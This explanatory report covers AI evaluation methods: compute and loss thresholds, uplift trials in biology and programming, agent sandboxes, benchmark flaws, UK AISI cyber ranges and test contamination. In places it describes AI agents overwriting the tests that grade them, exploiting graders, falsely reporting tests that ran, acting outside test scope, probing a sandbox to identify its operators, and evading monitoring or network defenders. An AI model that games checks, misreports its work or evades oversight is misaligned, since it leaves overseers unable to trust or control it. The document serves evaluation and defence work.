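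The link between compute and capability has since weakened. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now get much of their improvement from later training in reasoning, model-generated data, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Rules that count only part of this work can miss a large gain in capability.

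Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls about sixfold per year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years by one that needs about 3 × 10²⁴, which would fall below a fixed threshold of 10²⁶. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold depending on the family of models used to calibrate it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency directly in small training runs. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains amount to a little less than a doubling each year, excluding any gains from training after pretraining.

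Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the same problem from inside a company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some of the most capable in the world, and outsiders' estimates of their compute were usually too high. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it may be a better guide to a company's capabilities than to a particular model's.

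Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in data and methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

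Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. It misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Developers can change the number by altering the training data or the format of the test. A limit could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's text, illustrate the first drawback:

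| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores lower on the index than o1 and o3. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

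Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could probably build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so its loss would understate its capabilities. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, and useful alongside other measures.

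Kaplan proposes tracking general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. Anthropic would share data on all three with OpenAI and others. Companies would first have to agree on the tests, because each measures loss with its own code. For now, outsiders can compare only how fast each company's loss falls.

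## Measuring what changes when people use AI

Rook got 75% of the tax office's cases right, and trained advisers averaged 82%. Neither figure shows what would happen if the advisers used Rook. If Rook's mistakes were unrelated to theirs and they could always recognise the better answer, they would fail only when both were wrong, in 0.18 × 0.25 = 4.5% of cases, and their accuracy would rise to 95.5%. If they copied whatever Rook wrote, their accuracy would fall to 75%. Rook's score is therefore compatible with either a gain of 13.5 points or a loss of 7, depending on how the advisers use it.

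Uplift is the difference between what people with access to AI achieve and what people without it achieve. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who measure uplift, mostly through randomised controlled trials (RCTs), for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. Uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about releasing and governing advanced AI.

### Designing a trial

The basic estimator is a subtraction:

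uplift = (average result with AI) − (average result without AI)

Each adviser either has Rook or doesn't, so the office never sees both results for the same person on the same case. If advisers could choose, the keenest would probably take Rook, and they might have done better anyway. Random assignment avoids this problem because a coin flip is unrelated to skill or enthusiasm. The two groups then differ only in access to Rook and by chance, and the standard error accounts for chance. Advisers who get Rook but never open it should stay in their group, since removing them would bring personal choice back into the comparison.

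Uplift depends on what "without AI" means. Suppose trainee advisers get 60% of cases right unaided, 75% with a search engine, 80% with last year's model and 82% with Rook. Rook's uplift is then 22 percentage points over no tools, 7 over the search engine and 2 over last year's model. The first figure measures the tool's whole contribution, the second what it adds to resources everyone has, and the third what a new release changes. A company deciding whether Rook is too dangerous to release needs the second or third, because people would still have search engines and older models if it withheld Rook.

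The office also has to decide how many people to test. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If each adviser handles one case and the office hopes for a rise from 82% to 90%, it needs

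7.85 × (0.1476 + 0.09) / 0.08² ≈ 292 advisers per group.

A rise of only 4 points would take about 1,315 per group.

Giving each adviser 20 cases reduces the number of advisers needed, but by less than a factor of 20, because a good adviser tends to get most cases right. If the correlation between two answers from the same adviser is 0.1, the office needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many answers as it would if they were independent. That comes to 43 advisers per group, which is much easier to arrange.

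### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI models blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

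The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. With so few successes, the study could have detected only a very large effect on this outcome. By the formula above, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people per group, or about 250 with the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used.

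The outcomes that more people reached suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. This second comparison is weaker evidence because it drops people after random assignment, and having AI may have affected who stayed. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a model that pools the tasks. It estimates a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

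Results were very different in a test done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but those figures appear to be odds ratios. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. On one set of virology questions, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%.

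The two studies used different people and tasks, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of working in a laboratory. Still, it fits what participants in the laboratory trial reported. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went on. On-screen advice can directly improve an on-screen answer, but a beginner doing laboratory work also needs manual skill.

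### Experienced programmers

METR tested people at the other end of the range of skill. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 programmers to work on software they had helped maintain for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether they could use AI on it. Assigning tasks instead of people lets each programmer serve as their own comparison, which is how a trial with 16 participants could detect anything. The measure was

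S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI not allowed) − 1

A negative S means that AI saves time. The raw averages gave an S of +34%, but judging by the programmers' own forecasts, the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. After adjusting for this, S was +19%, so work still took longer with AI.

Neither the programmers nor the experts expected this result. The programmers forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. Asking people how much AI helps them is therefore a poor substitute for timing them. Becker and colleagues stress that the result applies to people who know large, mature projects very well, and that newcomers might well benefit.

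METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would then save 20% of the total time. If the programmer keeps those four out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. Random assignment can't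 correct this, because programmers withhold the tasks before they are assigned.

Some problems also arose after tasks were randomly assigned. One programmer completed none of the tasks meant to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

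METR is considering other designs, each with drawbacks. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay would make people more likely to follow the rules. Fixed tasks would stop programmers from choosing what to submit, but would be less like their own work. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce task selection, but more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants.

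### What to count

Time to finish a task is a useful outcome if somebody defines the task before the coin flip. Many other studies of programmers count lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (changes submitted for others to review), and found increases of 14% to 51%. AI can raise these counts without any more work getting done, because it may write longer code for the same purpose or lead people to split one change into several. In METR's first trial, programmers produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but they took 19% longer.

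Even a real increase in coding may have little effect on what reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise to match. One possible explanation is that coding is only part of the work. If it makes up 36% of the effort behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while testing, review and planning take as long as before, total effort falls to

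0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, and the team can make 30% more releases. A company that wants to know whether AI makes programmers busier at their keyboards could count changes to the code. One that wants more finished products should count releases, and check their quality as well.

The same choice affected the biology trial, which showed no benefit on the main outcome but suggested some on the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial, so they couldn't pick whichever result looked best afterwards. The intermediate steps still matter for judging risk, because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish the task in sixteen weeks.

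### Results that go out of date

The biology trial's results came out in February 2026, nearly eight months after it began in June 2025. At METR's recent estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would double twice in that time. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to beginners using mid-2025 models and can't be used as a limit on what today's models add.

The programming trials give direct but shaky evidence that results age. The first trial found a 19% loss of time with AI. Less than a year later, the estimate for returning programmers was an 18% saving. The size of the change is very uncertain because the intervals overlap and selection distorted the second result. METR nonetheless thinks that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, partly because participants said so.

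New models can also appear during a trial. Researchers who stick with the original model get a clear answer about a product that people may soon stop using. If they let participants switch, the result is an average over several models, and they may be unable to tell which one helped. The solutions that Paskov and colleagues collected include versioned testing infrastructure, which records exactly what people used, and standard libraries of tasks. With both, a later team could repeat a trial with a new model and know that the tasks had stayed the same.

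Several bodies are trying to standardise the method. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers uplift studies and benchmarks for general-purpose AI (GPAI). It organises its suggestions by stage (design, implementation, execution and documentation) and aims for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A study has internal validity if access to AI caused the difference it measured, which METR's second trial could not establish.

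In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) borrow a framework of four validities from social science: internal, external, construct and statistical conclusion validity. The last concerns whether the data support the claimed effect. They add a fifth principle covering transparency and repeatability.

The US government's guidance, SP 2400-801, is still a draft. NIST requested comments on it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November.

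### Watching a system in use

Trials take place under conditions that researchers set, and some effects appear only in ordinary use. NIST's ARIA pilot partly addressed this by adding field tests with ordinary people to its scripted tests and red teaming. The meal-planning assistant got a much lower risk score in the field tests than in the scripted ones. Ordinary users may have run into its faults less often than the scripts did, but the samples were small, so the difference could be due to chance. The scores also don't measure uplift, because they don't show how well people would have planned their meals without the assistant.

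Monitoring continues this work after a system is released. NIST AI 800-4 combines findings from practitioner workshops and a systematic literature review. NIST says the document aims to identify current practices and challenges, which makes it more a survey than a standard.

Data from real use are especially useful for finding rare failures. If Rook gives a ruinous answer once in 10,000 questions, a trial with 600 questions has only a 6% chance of including one. A website that gets a million questions a year would produce about 100, though somebody would have to notice them. Field data can also show whether advisers lose skills after a year of relying on Rook, and whether people start using it for work that nobody had thought to test. METR's programmers similarly turned to tasks that suited their agents.

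Working out what caused a change is harder. Suppose the tax office gives Rook to all its advisers and later compares the cases in which they used it with the rest:

| | Simple cases | Complex cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Rook | 92% of 800 right | 60% of 200 right | 85.6% |
| Without Rook | 95% of 200 right | 65% of 800 right | 71.0% |

The advisers were less accurate with Rook on both kinds of case, but their overall accuracy was almost 15 points higher with it, only because they mostly used it for simple cases. This is confounding, in which another factor that affects the result also differs between the groups. The office recorded the case type, so it can correct for that, but it can't correct directly for factors it didn't record, such as how tired the adviser was.

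Comparing this year with last year has a similar weakness, because tax rules may have changed, experienced staff may have left, and Rook's developer may have updated the model. Usage figures don't establish a tool's effect either. METR notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub, a large site for sharing code, but that share doesn't show how much of the work people would have done without it.

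Access to data is another obstacle, because logs may contain taxpayers' private details or a company's trade secrets. In March 2026 CAISI, as the centre was then called, agreed to work with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software lets outsiders analyse data without collecting it in one place. NIST expects the research to inform advice on measuring how AI affects productivity, among other things.

If the office plans ahead, it could avoid much of the confounding by introducing Rook in half its branches, chosen at random, and in the other half six months later. Until then, the waiting branches provide a fair comparison under real working conditions. With only a few branches, chance differences between them could hide all but a large effect. The comparison also ends once every branch has Rook, so detecting harm that takes years to appear would require a longer wait, which the office may not accept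 if Rook seems to be working.

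## Building environments to test AI agents

Rook answers questions without changing anything in the tax office's systems. An agent that repairs software or rebooks flights does change the systems it works in, so testers need to give it a place where mistakes do no harm. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that the qualities that make agents useful, such as autonomy and flexibility, also make them harder to evaluate. A test for an agent needs a realistic environment and a way to judge the state the agent leaves it in.

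### One repair job in eight parts

The tax office uses a program to calculate penalties of £10 for each day a return is late, but the program counts one day too many. A return that arrives on the deadline costs the taxpayer £10 instead of nothing, and one that arrives three days late costs £40 instead of £30. The office is considering using an agent called Magpie (also invented) to fix faults like this, and an evaluator turns this one into a test.

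| Part | In this test | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The faulty program, a list of invented taxpayers and a fixed date, all restored before each run | A repaired file left over from one run gives away the answer in the next |
| Instructions | "People who file on the deadline get a £10 penalty. Find the cause and repair it." | The grader checks something that the instructions never mentioned |
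| Tools and permissions | Magpie can read, edit and run the program, but can't open the grader | Magpie can change the test it has to pass |
| Simulated user | A language model plays the colleague who reported the fault | The "colleague" gives away the cause, or invents a second fault |
| Resource limits | Two processors, 4 GB of memory, one hour | A run ends just before Magpie finishes |
| Isolation | No connection to the internet or the office network | Magpie finds the repair online, or changes real tax records |
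| Logs | Every command, result, edit and message, with times | Nobody can tell a poor repair from a broken tool |
| Grader | A program that submits returns on ten dates and checks the penalties | It accepts wrong repairs or rejects right ones |

In a successful run, Magpie reads the complaint and asks the colleague whether people who filed late were also overcharged. It finds the line that counts the days, removes the extra day, tries a few dates and reports that it has finished. The evaluator's software then cuts off Magpie's access, runs the grader, saves the logs and restores the starting state.

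Small oversights can spoil such a test. For example, if the fault comes from a real project, the project's history of code changes may include the official repair. The evaluator has to remove that repair and every later change from the history.

Isolation has to keep information from getting in as well as keep the agent from getting out. In work published in April 2026, AISI staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off area for running software, on their research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, OpenClaw identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. Weak isolation can also affect outsiders. AISI reviewed 122 runs of cyber tests with internet access and found 19 cases of agents acting outside the scope of the test, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026).

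Evaluators can reuse existing software for some of this. AISI made its testing framework, Inspect, open source in April 2024. It includes the components most tests need, such as prompts, tools, multi-turn conversations and grading by another model. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests and a toolkit for sandboxes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also mentions Moonshot, a similar package from Singapore. Using the same software removes one reason two laboratories might get different scores, although a bug in it would affect them both.

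### Passing without the skill, and marking the work wrongly

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test of an agent. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

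Magpie's test would lack task validity if Magpie could copy the official repair from the project's history, because it could then pass without being able to diagnose a fault. The test would also lack task validity if the sandbox were missing a package the program needs, because even an excellent programmer would then fail.

The grader can also accept a wrong repair or reject a correct one. Suppose Magpie leaves the counting error in place and adds a rule that nobody who files on the deadline pays a penalty. That stops the complaint, but a taxpayer who files three days late still pays £40. A grader would accept this repair if it tested only the deadline date. If it instead compared Magpie's code with the official repair line by line, it would reject a correct repair that was written differently.

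The effect on scores is easy to calculate. If the grader accepts a share a of wrong work and rejects a share r of right work, an agent that really completes a share s of its tasks will score

s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × a

With a = 20% and r = 5%, an agent that completes 60% of its tasks scores 65%, and one that completes 20% scores 35%. The real gap of 40 points shrinks to 30 because the weaker agent produces more wrong work for the grader to accept. The better agent still ranks first, but it might not if the grader's error rates differed between agents, for instance because one had learned to exploit graders.

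### What Zhu and colleagues found

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on a study of 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of problems. They applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. They also used the checklist to improve an eleventh, CVE-Bench, which tests computer security skills. The table gives their estimates of how much some of the flaws matter.

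| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | On tasks where the right response is to refuse, doing nothing counts as success | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| CVE-Bench (computer security) | One check counts some failed attacks as successful | About 33 points too high |
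| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers fed into the code, but not their arrangement | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader accepts padded or empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (its web browser section) | 13 of 46 tasks broke when real websites changed | 28 points too low |

The τ-bench result is the most embarrassing one, since an agent built on GPT-4o scored only 35% on the same airline tasks.

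These figures measure different things. The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures show what an agent could score without doing the work, and they are not evidence that any ranked agent scored that way. The CVE-Bench and KernelBench figures come from work by real agents. The OSWorld figure looks like an upper limit, because it equals the share of tasks that were broken (13 of 46, or 28%) and would be right only if the tested agent could solve all of them once they were repaired. The assessment dates from July 2025, and maintainers may have fixed some of the flaws since.

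Small flaws can still matter when the leading agents have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software. Incorrect repairs passed the tests on only 5.2% of tasks, but this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

The checklist has 43 items. Ten concern task validity:

- Tools: state which versions the agent should use, make sure that outside services are available and can handle the traffic, and stop the test if one fails.
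- Surroundings: clear away everything from earlier runs, keep the agent away from the answers, and freeze the environment when the benchmark comes out.
- Construction: check the answers and the set-up, write a program that solves the task automatically, and look into odd results from trial runs.

Another 20 items concern outcome validity, and which of them apply depends on what the agent produces. For written answers, the grader should recognise equivalent wording and not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. For code, somebody should check the tests and make sure they cover unusual inputs. If the agent changes a database or a set of files, the grader should accept every correct final state and also check that nothing changed that should have stayed the same. Magpie's grader should therefore check the penalties and also confirm that the list of taxpayers is intact.

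The last 13 items cover reporting. Under these, developers should publish the data and code, guard against contamination, estimate how much any remaining flaws affect the scores, and report statistical significance and baselines. For eight of the ten benchmarks, developers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design.

The automatic solution and the agent that does nothing are especially worthwhile checks. The first proves that a task is possible. The second takes almost no effort to run and would have exposed the problem in τ-bench immediately. Odd results can also reveal flaws. Zhu and colleagues found a second flaw in CVE-Bench because agents kept passing one kind of task in trial runs, and success rates fell by 10 points after they fixed it.

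### Hardware and time limits

A well-designed test can still give different scores on different computers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks whose developers recommend how much memory and processing power to use. Anthropic ran the same Claude model and agent software under six hardware settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the loosest had no limit.

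| Limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and hardly changed the score because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from approaches that work only on a computer with ample resources. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing many software packages, which uses up the memory before they have written any code, while others write the mathematics themselves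 and need very little memory.

Both approaches are valid, and the right memory limit depends on the computers the agent will use in practice. If the tax office plans to run Magpie on small machines, a test with no memory limit will overstate its performance.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction across several of its own models but has not tested other companies' models rigorously. It recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system stops the task. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the settings have been documented and matched. The uncertainty from differing settings adds to the ordinary margin of error.

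Time limits can matter in the same way. If a repair normally takes Magpie 50 minutes and every step takes 25% longer, the repair will take 62.5 minutes and miss a one-hour limit. Anthropic noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this effect.

Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to reset its limits. In version 4.0, every task has an eight-hour limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

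The team also removed eight tasks and repaired 19. Of the eight, two had become too easy, models refused to do two, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The version number now shows users what to do with old results. If the first digit changes, they have to rerun the test. If the second changes, they only have to regrade saved results, and if the third changes, the old scores are still valid. More benchmark developers should adopt this system, because scores from before the 19 repairs are not comparable with scores from after them.

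### The UK's simulated company networks

Testing some skills requires a much larger environment than one faulty program. AISI tests whether agents can attack computer networks, partly to learn how soon defenders must prepare. It first adapted public "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these were not enough because they were unrealistic, limited in complexity, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

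AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services with weaknesses that an attacker has to exploit in sequence. The agent starts each run with some access to the network. AISI said its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the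 security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

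Leaving out a planted route makes a success more informative, because the agent can't be finding something the test's designer hid. It also makes a failure harder to interpret, because the evaluator doesn't know whether a way in exists until a model or a person gets in. For the same reason, this kind of test can't have the automatic solution that Zhu and colleagues recommend. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became much more informative once the newer models had succeeded, which showed that a way in existed.

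GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 100% for its success rate on that item. But Zero Energy is a single item, so the runs provide little evidence about how the model would do on other networks.

Three features of the test also limit how far its results apply to real companies. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what an ordinary user could do with the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

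Defenders could greatly reduce an agent's success rate. For example, an attack might involve 40 actions that a security team could notice, each with an independent 5% chance of detection. If one detection ends the attack, an agent that always succeeds on an unwatched network would succeed only 0.95⁴⁰ = 13% of the time. An agent that knew about the defenders might be more careful, though. With only 10 noticeable actions, it would succeed 60% of the time. Testers can't work out the real success rate from runs in which the agent had no reason to hide.

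The setup error gave extra access at the start of the test, so the success rates apply to an attacker who already has that access. Fixing the error and rerunning the test would show how much the access helped. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, then the access alone was not enough.

The result is still important. The range separated two models from an earlier one, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than half the time and money of GPT-6 Astra. Success rates no longer distinguish the two newest models, so AISI will need a harder range, preferably one with defenders. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

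### Testing the whole system

The tax office would use Magpie as part of a product in which the model searches the office's documents, uses its tools and passes its answers through filters. Suppose the model gives a right answer 95% of the time when it has the right document, the search finds that document 90% of the time, and the filter lets 97% of right answers through. If these chances are independent and a missing document always leads to a wrong answer, the product is right only about 83% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97).

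Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends that evaluators access a system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations, but without affecting live services. It also recommends test cases that resemble real use, so a system that writes medical notes should be tested on summarising consultations, not on answering multiple-choice questions.

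The guidance recommends measuring both an agent's result and how the agent reached it. If the office requires Magpie to back up a file, edit it and then test it, the grader should check that order. If Magpie may choose its own method, checking milestones and the final state makes more sense, because a strict check of the steps would reject good work. Evaluators should also compare what the agent did with what it said it did, because reporting a successful test that never ran is worse than admitting the test was skipped.

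To set pass marks, Singapore AISI suggests listing failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and comparing everything else with an earlier version, a similar system or human performance. For Magpie, the list could include deleting a taxpayer's record, and testers could compare the quality of repairs with that of the office's own programmers.

An earlier Singaporean project suggests why general benchmarks are of limited use here. The Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check the safety of content in public-facing applications. Most used test data written for the particular application, and many added red teaming or simulations. The AI Verify Foundation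 describes how one firm tested Changi Airport's virtual assistant by generating many realistic scenarios to look for invented facts, toxic content and unnecessary refusals.

Results from such tailored tests, like those from the TEVV-Athlon, are hard to compare. Singapore AISI lists this as an open problem and suggests shared reporting standards as part of the solution.

### Choosing an environment

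The more an environment resembles real life, the harder it usually is to repeat a test in it exactly.

| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Cost | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static question set, such as the 300 tax cases | Low, because nothing changes in response to the model | High | Low | High |
| Software sandbox, such as the penalty repair | Moderate | High if nothing inside depends on the outside world | Moderate | High if the isolation works |
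| Simulation, such as Zero Energy | Moderate to high, depending on what it omits | Moderate, especially with simulated people | High to build, lower to run | High if the isolation works |
| Physical testbed, such as a closed track for driverless cars | High for the machine, lower for the people around it | Moderate, because of weather and wear | High | Accidents are possible, but in a controlled place |
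| Supervised real-world trial | Highest | Low | High | Real people can come to harm |

OSWorld favored realism over repeatability, while a NIST project did the reverse. OSWorld used live websites, which made its tests realistic, but the tests broke when the sites changed. In NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, an agent writes a research report from a fixed collection of documents. A language model then compares every citation with its source to check whether the source supports the claim, whether the report leaves out important qualifications, and whether the evidence is strong enough for a claim that broad. Because the documents stay the same, another laboratory can repeat the test years later. But the test doesn't measure how well an agent finds good sources on the open web, which is a large part of research.

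A staging copy is a duplicate of a working system that programmers use to try out changes. As a test environment, it falls between a simulation and a live trial. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to look for security flaws in a staging copy of its own research platform. The models found several, including one that could have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise was realistic because nobody had planted the flaws, but without a complete list of them, AISI couldn't count how many the models missed.

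The European Union's AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", which are legal arrangements rather than software environments. A company agrees a plan with a public authority, then develops or tests its system under supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. The company remains liable for harm to other people. Such a trial can reveal problems that no simulation includes, but the results are a poor basis for ranking systems because companies volunteer and each follows its own plan.

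The tax office could use several of these environments in turn. It could try a dozen agents on invented faults, test the best three on real faults in a staging copy, and let the winner propose changes to the live program, with a programmer approving each one. It should also test one or two of the weaker agents in the staging copy. If they do worse than the best three again, the office has some evidence that the test on invented faults predicts performance on real ones, and it can use that test again next year. If they do just as well, the test probably doesn't predict that performance reliably.

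## When the model has seen the test, cheats or knows it is being tested

What a model knows about a test can change its score, because the test consists of text and software that the model itself works with. Rook may have learned the tax office's worked cases during training. Magpie may come across the official repair or find a weakness in the grader. Either model may also behave differently if something in the task suggests that it is being tested.

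### Contamination

Test items can end up in a model's training data because developers train models on text from the web, which includes many benchmarks and their answers. A developer can delete exact copies, but that leaves translations, forum threads about the questions, and practice problems modelled on them.

Suppose the training data included a share c of the items, the model gets all of those right, and its accuracy on the rest is s. Its score is

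c + (1 − c) × s

If Rook's true accuracy is 70% and a fifth of the cases were in its training data, it scores 76%.

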